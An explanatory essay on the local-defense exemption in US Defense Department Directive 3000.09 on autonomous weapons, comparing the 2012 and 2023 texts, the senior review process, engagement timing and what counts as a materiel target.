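# The local-defense exemption in US autonomous weapons policy (DoD Directive 3000.09)

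## The directive and the review that exempt weapons skip

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it on 25 January 2023. The directive is an internal rule that binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies, and the department can rewrite it without going to Congress.

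The directive relies mainly on a senior review. Three top Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops can use it in operations. One of the exceptions, the local-defense exemption, covers weapons that intercept incoming missiles, aircraft or drones to protect bases and crewed ships or vehicles when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle shot by shot.

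The directive covers weapons from design through testing to use in combat. It applies to both lethal and nonlethal force, whether kinetic (a bullet or missile) or non-kinetic (a jamming signal). It excludes unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers onto the target by laser or wire, and cyber capabilities.

### Who picks the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ..." Engaging a target means using force against it. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on the transmitter. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of target but doesn't need to know which radar it will hit.

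An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement, even after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The standard American example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on Navy ships. In automatic mode, it detects and tracks incoming missiles and fires on them without needing anyone's approval, while a sailor watches and can stop it.

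A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular enemy aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though the pilot does nothing more after launch. Software in such a weapon may find and identify candidates, rank them, time the shot and guide the missile, as long as a person decides what to attack. Under the glossary's definition, a target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A weapon sent to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley is therefore autonomous.

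The same missile can work as a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon, depending on how the crew uses it. Some missiles switch on their seeker only in mid-flight and then lock onto whatever is in view. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. A crew that fired the same missile into an area without selecting a target there would in effect be using an autonomous weapon. A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous for the review, no matter how rarely anyone intends to use the autonomous one.

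*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls this definition functional rather than physical, meaning that it depends on a person's role in targeting and not on what the machine is made of. People still misunderstand it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a serious gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons, but he wants the department to update its definitions rather than start again.

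### Human judgment, which is not the same as human approval

When the 2023 version of the directive came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous ones.

The directive requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not require a person to approve each shot. The glossary does not define "appropriate", but senior reviewers look for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon, which suggests that the drafters did not mean only the decision to fire. A commander who decides where to switch the weapon on, for how long and against what kind of target has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then fires forty times without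 further human approval. Whether that is enough judgment depends on the weapon and the setting, and the directive leaves that decision to the people who design, review and use the weapon.

Officials have blurred the distinction. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 a Defense Department official told the outlet that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the 2023 text. The official's statement is defensible if it means that a person always decides to activate the weapon, but it contradicts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon if it means that a person approves each engagement.

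### The senior review, step by step

If no exemption applies, the service or agency that wants an autonomous weapon starts the review by sending a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, to the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. A standing working group supports the reviewers. Its members come from the acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff.

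Three officials must give approval before formal development begins: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. In a major program, formal development starts at "Milestone B", the decision point after early technology work, and in other programs it starts after the preliminary design review. Engineers can therefore do much of the exploratory work before any senior official has to review it.

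At this stage the three officials verify that:

1. The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.
2. The weapon completes its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend, and otherwise breaks off or gets fresh operator input.
3. The design and the concept of employment together account for risks to non-targets.
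4. Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity minimize the probability and consequences of failures.
5. Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, to a standard that fits the harm a mistaken engagement could do.
6. If the weapon contains AI, plans exist to keep it consistent with the department's AI Ethical Principles and its Responsible AI pathway, a strategy for putting those principles into practice.
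7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

The glossary defines "minimize" in item 4 to mean reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. It does not mean reducing the risk as far as possible, which a weapon could do by never firing.

Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research chief as an approver, and the other two officials must approve the weapon again. Many of the earlier requirements still apply, but with results required instead of plans. Training, doctrine and controls must have been shown to work when commanders and operators use them. Testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Someone must be monitoring the weapon's environment, data inputs and use for changes that could cause failures, and the legal review must be complete.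 Fielding means any operational use, including that of a prototype, but not tests, exercises or experiments. A weapon that is denied approval at either stage cannot proceed.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review, at both stages, if it differs so much in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive uses the phrase "substantially differ" but doesn't specify how much difference is substantial. The department's reading of that phrase matters a lot for weapons built on machine learning, because engineers may retrain them often.

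Weapons that are not exempt can also skip the senior review if the Deputy Secretary of Defense grants a waiver. Any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may request one "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit or reporting requirement for a waiver. In 2012 the waiver could not cover the legal review, but the 2023 text dropped that restriction. On a plain reading, this change has a limited effect, because the waiver covers only the senior review, and a different part of the directive still requires the services to review every weapon's legality. A waiver would remove the senior officials' check that the lawyers had done that legal review.

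### The exemption in 2012 and in 2023

The local-defense exemption is one sentence with two branches, and most of the arguments about it turn on single phrases.

| Element | 2012, paragraph 4.c.(2) | 2023, paragraph 1.2.d.(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of weapon | "Human-supervised autonomous weapon systems" | "Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems" |
| What it does | "select and engage targets" | "select and engage materiel targets" |
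| Limit on targets | "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | No separate phrase; the word "materiel" sets the limit |
| Purpose | "for local defense" | "for local defense" |
| Kind of attack | "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" |
| Defending bases | "Static defense of manned installations" | "Static defense of installations with personnel" |
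| Where the weapon may stand | No wording on this | "including networked defense", where the weapon "is not co-located with the installation" |
| Defending platforms | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" |

The change from "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised" seems to be cosmetic, since the definition is the same apart from the word "human". The new target wording and the two references to networked defense are substantive changes. The purpose and the kind of attack did not change, and neither version defines "local defense", "time-critical" or "saturation".

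The official who spoke to Breaking Defense called the 2023 reissue "not a major policy change". In the commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the 2012 directive, called it the first major policy update since that directive. Both descriptions can be right, because the review kept its basic form while the exemptions grew.

The other weapons that skip the senior review are:

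- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that fire on materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, an exemption new in 2023;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for which the 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

### What an exempt weapon still owes

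An exempt weapon still goes through the department's ordinary acquisition process, where someone has to decide to buy and field it. The department expects officials to document why the exemption applies, and nearly all the directive's general duties still apply to the weapon.

The directive first requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, whichever acquisition route the program takes. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behavior. When engineers change a weapon after its initial operational tests, testers must confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data.

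The services must have lawyers review each weapon for compliance with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment and give them controls that trained people can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may use force) and the weapon system safety rules, which guard against accidental death, injury and damage. Combatant commanders also need the senior officials' approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

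This list is very similar to the seven checks of the senior review. The exemption keeps most of the substantive standards but removes the senior officials outside the weapon's own service who would confirm twice that the service has met them. One check, that the design and concept of employment together account for risks to non-targets, has no close equivalent among the general duties. For an exempt weapon, the law of war and the duty to minimize unintended engagements must cover those risks. That is probably adequate for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but less obviously so for one that fires above a town.

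So the exemption's safety depends on the ordinary checks, some of which give reason for concern. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Responsible AI pathway. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of the pathway's 64 efforts incomplete as of April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. Some of the incomplete efforts may have little to do with weapons, but a program office that wants to comply is still working from a plan that the department has only partly carried out.

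Counter-drone weapons, an obvious candidate for the exemption, face more direct pressure. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo that aimed to speed up safety reviews and told approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. A corrected version followed on 5 November. Officials must now record any delay or denial of a request to employ counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone hub, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. She mentions no comparable requirement to record the risk of acting too soon. Under Directive 3000.09, the General Counsel's role in legal reviews is mainly to coordinate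 those of weapons that go to senior review. The corrected memo sends completed legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to the General Counsel, so lawyers outside the service will see them.

### The text in force

The January 2023 directive should already have been updated. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (formerly the Secretary of Defense in the administration's usage) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The order came during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked for contract terms that would keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, and that Hegseth had insisted that the Pentagon be able to use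 them for any purpose it deemed lawful.

The memorandum gives the drafters little detail. The update must account for fast-changing AI capabilities and ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also fit the administration's wider AI policy, which calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and systems that are reliable, steerable and controllable. The memorandum doesn't mention the senior review or its exemptions, so a drafter could cite rapid deployment to widen an exemption or reliability and control to narrow it. In a letter that month, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the department how it balanced rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation by adversaries and what safeguards protected civilians in countries that host US forces.

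The 2012 directive, as Carter signed it, already required the department to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years, so CSIS is slightly off in describing the yearly review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The new cycle is much shorter, and the president ordered it.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026, and as of 4 December 2026 no reissued directive had come to light. The department's issuances website still carries the January 2023 version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, in a copy from June 2026, also dates the latest update to that month, and on 24 July Tan was still treating the revision as work to come. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, covers a memo about a new four-star headquarters for drones and robotic weapons. It does not mention a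 new autonomy directive, which suggests, but does not prove, that none had been issued. The department could have signed a successor without publishing it, though it released both earlier versions to the public. Unless it has done so, the 2023 wording governs, including the exemption shown in the right-hand column of the table.

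## Why fast defensive weapons were excused from review

The directive gives no reason for the local-defense exemption, so the best evidence of its purpose is what the drafters said later. The fullest account is in Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons by the official who led the 2012 working group. He published it six years after the directive and had an interest in showing that the policy made sense, but his account fits the 2012 text closely.

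### Green lights and yellow lights

Scharre compares the policy to traffic lights. In 2012, three classes of weapon that militaries already used widely got a "green light": semi-autonomous weapons such as homing missiles, supervised defensive weapons such as the Navy's Aegis air-defense system, and non-lethal weapons such as radar jammers. Developers who used autonomy in ways "consistent with existing practices" followed the normal acquisition rules and needed no extra permission. Weapons that used autonomy in a new way got a "yellow light", meaning they had to go through the senior review, and no class of weapon got a red light.

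The drafters were therefore separating familiar uses of autonomy from novel ones. When the directive came out, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had urged the department that summer to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". Given that advice, a rule requiring three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to review every new missile defense would probably have met resistance.

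For years, no weapon came up for review under the directive. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Obama and one of the three officials whose approval was required, told Scharre that the department had never had anything "even remotely close to autonomously lethal". Taken literally, that is wrong, because an Aegis ship in automatic mode meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and can shoot down a crewed aircraft. Kendall seems to have considered such defenses too ordinary to count.

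Put together from Scharre's writings, the case for the exemption has four premises:

1. Some attacks are too fast or too large for a person to approve each shot.
2. By 2012, militaries had fielded supervised automatic defenses against such attacks for decades.
3. These weapons fire on objects, near the people they protect.
4. A policy review by senior officials would therefore add little to the ordinary checks.

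### How much time a crew has

*Army of None* explains that a defender facing unguided shells or bombs could ride out a barrage because most of them would miss. Guided missiles mostly hit, so the defender has to shoot them down before they arrive, and an attacker who knows this will fire many at once. Scharre's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) traces the need for supervised autonomy directly to this threat and to how quickly defenders must react, which in some cases is far faster than humans can.

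A rough calculation shows how tight the time can be. All of its figures are illustrative and describe no particular ship or missile.

A ship's radar can't see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The distance at which that happens, in kilometers, is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height),

with both heights in meters. The 4.12 comes from the geometry of a sphere, with the Earth's radius enlarged by a third because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward. For an antenna 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, the formula gives 27.6 km. If the ship must stop the missile at least 5 km away, the missile has 22.6 km to cover first. That takes about 75 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and about 25 seconds at 900 m/s.

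The crew can't spend all that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a reliable track, the ship's interceptor needs 6 seconds to fly 5 km, and a person needs 10 seconds to judge each incoming missile.

| | Missiles at 300 m/s | Missiles at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to the 5 km line | 75 s | 25 s |
| Time left after tracking and interceptor flight | 64 s | 14 s |
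| Decisions one person can complete | 6 | 1 |
| Time one person needs for eight missiles | 80 s | 80 s |

One person can deal with a single missile at either speed, but not with eight at once. A second operator would cut the time needed for all eight to 40 seconds, which is enough against the slower missiles but not the faster ones. Armored vehicles have far less time, since a rocket fired from 150 m away at 300 m/s arrives in half a second. Scharre concluded in 2014 that no person could approve the shots of an active protection system, which destroys rockets and missiles just before they hit a vehicle.

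These numbers depend heavily on the sensors. If an aircraft carries the radar at 3,000 m and passes its data to the ship, the horizon moves out to about 235 km. The crew then has nearly 13 minutes against the slower missiles and just over 4 against the faster ones, before the same deductions. That is easily enough time for eight separate decisions in either case, so an attack that is too fast for a ship relying on its own radar can be manageable for one that receives data from an aircraft.

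A more serious objection is that a person doesn't have to approve each shot to stay in charge of target selection. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a whole target group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An operator who orders the ship to destroy a group of eight approaching missiles has arguably made one selection, which takes 10 seconds and fits even into the 14 seconds available against the faster missiles. Scharre applies the same reasoning to the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American anti-tank weapon that scatters forty small warheads over a column of vehicles. Each warhead finds its own vehicle, but he classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the column.

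This objection works only if the attack arrives as a group that the operator can see. If missiles come over the horizon from several directions during a minute or two, the operator must make a new selection for each arrival. An order to fire on whatever appears next would put the weapon in autonomous mode. The armored vehicle has no time for even one selection. The first premise therefore holds only for staggered attacks and very short warnings, not for missile defense in general.

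### Freedom to fire and freedom from review

The calculation is a reason to let a weapon fire without an operator's approval, but not to let its developers skip the senior review, which takes place years before the weapon is used. Even a two-year review would not slow the finished weapon's reactions in battle.

People often confuse exemption from the senior review with permission to fire, and the wording of the 2012 directive made that easy. It said the exempt weapons "may be used to select and engage targets", which reads like permission to fire, though the same paragraph required them to go through the ordinary acquisition approvals. The 2023 text is clearer because it just lists weapons that "do not require the senior review", but Scharre's notes on that text still describe the exemption as a section that "authorizes" such weapons. An exempt weapon still needs ordinary approval, and a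 weapon that isn't exempt can also fire without an operator's approval once it has passed the review.

Some officials have made the opposite mistake of thinking that no weapon could fire without a person's approval. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who in February 2021 was the division chief for capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, as saying that existing policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorize the engagement. CSIS called him "simply wrong". His office dealt with defenses against drones, which are among the weapons most likely to qualify for the exemption. Michael Horowitz directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review when the department reissued the directive in 2023. He wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025)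 that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders still often cite this nonexistent requirement.

The list of exemptions is evidence that speed wasn't the drafters' main reason for waiving the review. Two of the three classes exempted in 2012, semi-autonomous weapons and non-lethal jammers, had no condition about the speed of an attack. A new drone that hunted mobile missile launchers on its own would have needed the review, even if each launcher came into view for only a minute. The three exempt classes had in common that militaries already used them.

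Speed does help the case for skipping the review in one indirect way. The senior officials must check that a weapon's design allows appropriate human judgment, and this is largely settled if the only alternative to automatic fire is to let the missile hit. Kendall asked Scharre, if there isn't time for a person to act, "aren't you better off to let the machine do it?" But the officials must also check other things, including how reliable the weapon is and how well it resists tampering. An automatic defense that a ship badly needs could still mistake an airliner for a missile.

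The need to get a weapon to troops quickly is a different kind of urgency that might justify skipping the review, but the directive already allows for it through the Deputy Secretary's waiver, which covers one urgent case at a time. The exemption permanently covers a whole class of weapons, so its justification has to apply to the whole class. The other three premises are meant to provide that justification.

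### What decades of service show

The weapons were common. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defenses that had a supervised autonomous mode for attacks too fast for a human to respond to. Scharre gave the same number two months later in a talk for his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (*Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2015), and it is also in *Army of None*. All three sources appear to use the same count. The American examples are Phalanx, Aegis and the Army's Patriot air-defense missile. Others include Germany's MANTIS, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, and Israel's Trophy, which protects tanks.

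The count of countries with an automatic mode doesn't measure how much they used it. Kendall began his career in Army air defense during the Cold War and worked with the Hawk, an anti-aircraft missile. He told Scharre that the Hawk had an automatic mode "that we never used", though he could imagine turning it on in an extreme situation. A military can operate a weapon for thirty years and still have little experience with the mode that the exemption covers. Some of the experience has also been bad, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

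A second difficulty, which has grown since 2012, is that the exemption depends on what a weapon is for and has no condition about its software. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) agrees that autonomy in lethal weapons is "a half-century-old reality", but points out that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules. Engineers can, in principle, write down everything such software will do, but they can't do that for a neural network that has learned from examples to tell drones from birds. A new gun that relied on such a network could qualify for the exemption on the same terms as Phalanx.

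The drafters left the software out because they defined autonomy by who picks the target, which, as Scharre argues, is a separate matter from how intelligent the weapon is. That definition is a sensible way to identify autonomous weapons, but it's a poor guide to which weapons are familiar, because decades of experience with rule-based software reveal little about how a trained network will fail. The 2023 directive partly makes up for the lack of experience by setting testing requirements for AI, which exempt weapons must also meet. But the exemption's main justification was that the experience already existed, and the testing requirements don't show that it does.

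### Why the drafters expected limited harm

In *Army of None*, Scharre stresses that militaries had used these weapons narrowly. Operators set the rules for what the weapon could fire on, sometimes varying them by direction, angle and speed. The targets were generally missiles, rockets or aircraft, and the weapons defended vehicles and bases with people in them. Those people supervised the weapon and were next to it. Scharre told the UN meeting in 2015 that they could disable it by hand if it did not stop on command.

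Disabling a weapon limits how many mistakes it makes but may not prevent the first. Scharre conceded in 2014 that operators may not know a weapon is malfunctioning until it has fired on something it shouldn't have. If the weapon was firing at mortar rounds, the mistake may only waste an interceptor. But an aircraft is also an object, and a single mistake can kill everyone aboard.

Kendall gave Scharre an example of how a small change to a defensive weapon can make it more dangerous. On a visit to Israel, he sat in a tank fitted with Trophy while his hosts fired a rocket-propelled grenade close to it, and the system automatically intercepted the grenade. He then wondered about a system that also fired back at the source of the shot. That might prevent a second shot and save the crew, but it could kill anyone in the line of fire. The 2012 exemption covered only the interception, and the argument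 that the harm would be limited doesn't apply to return fire.

The most overlooked risk is political. At the UN, Scharre compared autonomous weapons to the trading programs behind the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes because automated trades interacted too fast for people to step in. He warned that a "flash war" could start the same way. He was talking about autonomous weapons in general, and a ship that only shoots at incoming missiles is much less likely to start one than a drone sent out to attack. But a defensive weapon that wrongly shoots down another country's patrol aircraft during a crisis could do political damage far beyond the loss of the aircraft. The Pentagon's policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs are well placed to weigh that danger, unlike most of the engineers and managers who run a weapons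 program.

### What the senior officials would have added

It is easy to argue against extra review for a weapon like Phalanx, which has been on Navy ships since about 1980. Every US weapon already goes through testing, reviews and management oversight. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, describes the senior review as "something more". If the department buys a slightly better version of a gun that crews have used for decades, the three officials will mostly ask questions that others have already answered. Their time is limited, and delay can also lead to deaths. Kendall asked how much risk the department should impose on its own people by withholding technology that could protect them.

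That reasoning is weaker when the weapon or the threat has changed. The passage of the 2012 directive that FAS quoted lists coding errors, jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure. An enemy planning a missile attack has good reason to try several of these on the defenses first, so even a gun that crews have used for thirty years may face a new kind of decoy.

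The exemption leaves a bigger gap when the weapon itself changes. The 2023 rule, which Scharre calls "particularly consequential", requires the senior officials to review substantially changed weapons again, but it doesn't apply to a weapon that stays within the exemption. Engineers could replace all of an exempt weapon's targeting software without the senior officials having to review either version. Testers would still have to examine the change under the ordinary rules.

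Scharre notes that Aegis and Patriot both have modes with different levels of autonomy, so new weapons of this type can't skip the review as semi-autonomous systems. They need another exemption, and local defense is the one that fits them.

The drafters could instead have listed the familiar weapons by name or excused each one until its next major change. A list would have needed constant upkeep, and every new model would have raised an argument about whether it was really new. Exempting the whole class avoided that work, but it meant that weapons nobody had designed in 2012 could be excused from review because of trust in Phalanx and Patriot.

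### What Horowitz said about the 2023 changes

When the department reissued the directive in January 2023, Horowitz played down the changes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* reports that he told reporters they were "clarifications and refinements" and that the department also had to update such guidance about every ten years. He said the old text had left some things unstated and may have added to the confusion about the policy. Nextgov's *DOD Official* (2023) reports that he described the changes the following month as largely a clean-up.

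Those descriptions fit most of the new text but not the words about networked defense. Scharre writes that the change "expands the set of supervised autonomous weapons that are permitted". The 2012 exemption, as he reads it, required the weapon to be in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Under the 2023 text, the weapon can be somewhere else. In 2015 he had told the UN that this physical access was one of the features that set these defenses apart. The change therefore also removed one of the reasons to expect limited harm.

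Neither DefenseScoop nor Garamone quotes an official explaining why, but there is a plausible military reason. *Army of None* describes how a weapon system may be spread over several platforms, so that an aircraft finds the target and a ship fires the missile. Requiring every launcher to be on the base or ship it defends would prevent some of the best defensive arrangements. Shared radar data can also give operators more time to decide, as in the airborne radar example. But an operator at another site can stop the weapon only through a communications link, and Scharre warns in the same book that such links are "by no means assured" in a war between advanced militaries.

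## What the weapon may fire on and what it may defend

To qualify for the local-defense exemption, a weapon may fire only on objects, and it must defend an installation with personnel or a platform with people aboard. In the phrase "materiel targets for local defense," the word "materiel" describes what the weapon fires on, though someone skimming the phrase could easily think the exemption is for weapons that guard equipment.

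A gun that shoots down drones over an occupied barracks can therefore qualify, but one meant to shoot intruders on foot or guard an unstaffed radar station can't. The exemption added in 2023 for uncrewed equipment doesn't cover the radar station either, because it applies only to vehicles and vessels. The directive sets no minimum number of people, so a depot with a single night guard seems to count as an installation with personnel.

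### What counts as materiel

The directive's glossary refers readers to the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* for the meaning of "materiel". The 2021 edition defines it as "all items necessary to equip, operate, maintain, and support military activities", whether for combat or administration.

The definition comes from the military's joint publication on logistics, so it was probably written to cover what a force must ship, store and repair, not what a gun may shoot at. People aren't materiel under this definition. They aren't "items", and other entries list "personnel and materiel" separately, for instance as the two things that move through a military airfield. But the definition doesn't distinguish between an empty item and one with people inside, so it covers a helicopter carrying twelve soldiers as well as a crate of ammunition.

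The dictionary's introduction says that terms suited to military doctrine "may not be optimal for policy developers", and this looks like an example. The directive also cites the dictionary without a date, so the logistics staff could change the reach of the exemption by revising the entry, without anyone amending the directive.

The 2012 version needed no definition, because it allowed targets in general "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Scharre thinks the new wording did not change the substance. He reads the exemption as covering weapons that target objects, such as aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles, but not people.

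On paper, the 2023 wording is slightly narrower than the 2012 wording because it doesn't cover ordinary civilian property. A family car isn't a human, so the 2012 exception didn't exclude it, but it isn't military materiel unless someone is using it for an attack. The practical difference is small, since the law of war already forbids deliberate attacks on civilian property. A lawyer could argue for a larger difference, because the Department of Defense already used "materiel targets" in 2012, one paragraph below that exception, for weapons such as jammers. Two different phrases so close together would normally have different meanings, but it is hard to find any other target that only one of them covers.

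### Five possible targets

The table shows how both wordings apply to five targets, assuming the weapon meets every other condition of the exemption. "Exempt" means only that a weapon intended for such targets can skip the senior review.

| Target | 2012: no "selecting humans as targets" | 2023: "materiel targets" | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Exempt | Exempt | Clear |
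| Drone with nobody aboard | Exempt | Exempt | Clear |
| Crewed aircraft | Exempt, if the target is the aircraft and not the pilot | Exempt, if an aircraft is still materiel with a crew inside | Very likely, but neither version states it |
| Crewed fast boat | Exempt, on the same condition | Exempt, on the same condition | Likely, with more doubt about small open boats |
| Person carrying a rocket launcher | Not exempt | Not exempt, although the launcher is materiel | Clear from the purpose, less so from the word |

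Crewed vehicles are the difficult case, and Scharre's reading is the most direct evidence about them. The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary supports his reading indirectly. Its examples of a specific target group are flights of enemy aircraft, formations of tanks and flotillas of vessels, so the Department evidently thought of crewed machines as targets in their own right. Its definition of an unintended engagement also refers to "persons or objects", treating the two as separate. Neither entry is about the exemption, so they do not prove Scharre right.

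The weapons that the exemption was meant to spare from senior review are better evidence on whether it covers crewed targets. Aegis and Patriot can shoot down aircraft as well as missiles. If the exemption excluded crewed targets, the automatic modes of both systems would have been candidates for senior review. Such a rule would also be hard to apply, because radar often can't show whether anyone is in the cockpit.

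Still, the result is somewhat artificial, because an operator who lets a weapon fire on fighter jets knows that each one has a pilot who may well die. ICRAC, an association of academics who want arms control for military robots, responded to the 2012 policy in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* and summed it up as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." That summary is wrong about crewed vehicles. Enemy tanks "tend to have human beings inside", as Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* points out.

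### Open boats and people with launchers

The fast boat is a harder case than the aircraft because the people in it may be exposed and easy to see. The glossary helps somewhat by defining target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", which suggests looking at what the weapon's sensors and software identify.

Suppose two guns defend a pier. One selects boats, using radar to find objects of a certain size and speed on the water. The other selects people, using a heat-sensing camera and software trained to pick out the person steering. Even if both guns would kill the same three men in a boat, on this reading whether a gun qualifies can depend on a detail of its recognition software that most officials would never see.

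Asking the same question leads to the wrong answer for a person carrying a rocket launcher. Training the software to look for the launcher, which is clearly materiel, wouldn't support a designer's claim that the weapon doesn't select humans, because the weapon can't realistically hit the launcher without hitting the person. By contrast, a shot at a boat can stop the attack by wrecking the engine, and the crew of a damaged aircraft may eject before it comes down.

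So we need to ask both whether the weapon identifies an object and whether it could stop that object without hitting anyone. The directive contains neither question, but together they produce the results that Scharre describes. They don't settle every case. A gunman on a motorcycle is riding a vehicle, and a shot could in principle stop the motorcycle without hitting him, but few people would be comfortable calling him a materiel target.

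After the person fires the rocket, an exempt weapon may shoot it down, but the exemption doesn't cover the kind of return fire that worried Kendall.

Counting crewed vehicles as materiel also affects which deaths the directive treats as failures. The 2012 directive defined an unintended engagement as a use of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend as targets. The 2023 definition refers to force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic argue in a review of the new directive that this change seems to exclude harm to people the weapon didn't target. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the purpose was to broaden the definition. The concern has some basis, but the 2023 definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase the review omits when it quotes the definition.

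Under either definition, it is a failure if the weapon mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and kills its crew, but not if it kills an enemy crew aboard a boat that the operators meant to hit. The danger of exempting weapons that fire on crewed craft therefore depends mainly on how well those weapons can tell attackers from other boats.

### The exemption for uncrewed vehicles

Under the 2012 directive, a weapon that defended an uncrewed ship needed senior approval, even if an identical weapon on a crewed ship did not. The 2023 directive removed that requirement by adding paragraph 1.2.d.(3), the uncrewed-vehicle exemption. As an example, Scharre notes that an Aegis system on an uncrewed ship no longer needs special approval.

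Like the local-defense exemption, the new paragraph requires that an operator be able to stop the weapon and that the targets be materiel. But it doesn't require the weapon to be for "local defense", or the threat to be a "time-critical" or "saturation" attack. The weapon must be "defending" the vehicle, but the paragraph doesn't mention an attack. Scharre, who rarely comments on the drafters' motives, notes the missing conditions with the word "interestingly".

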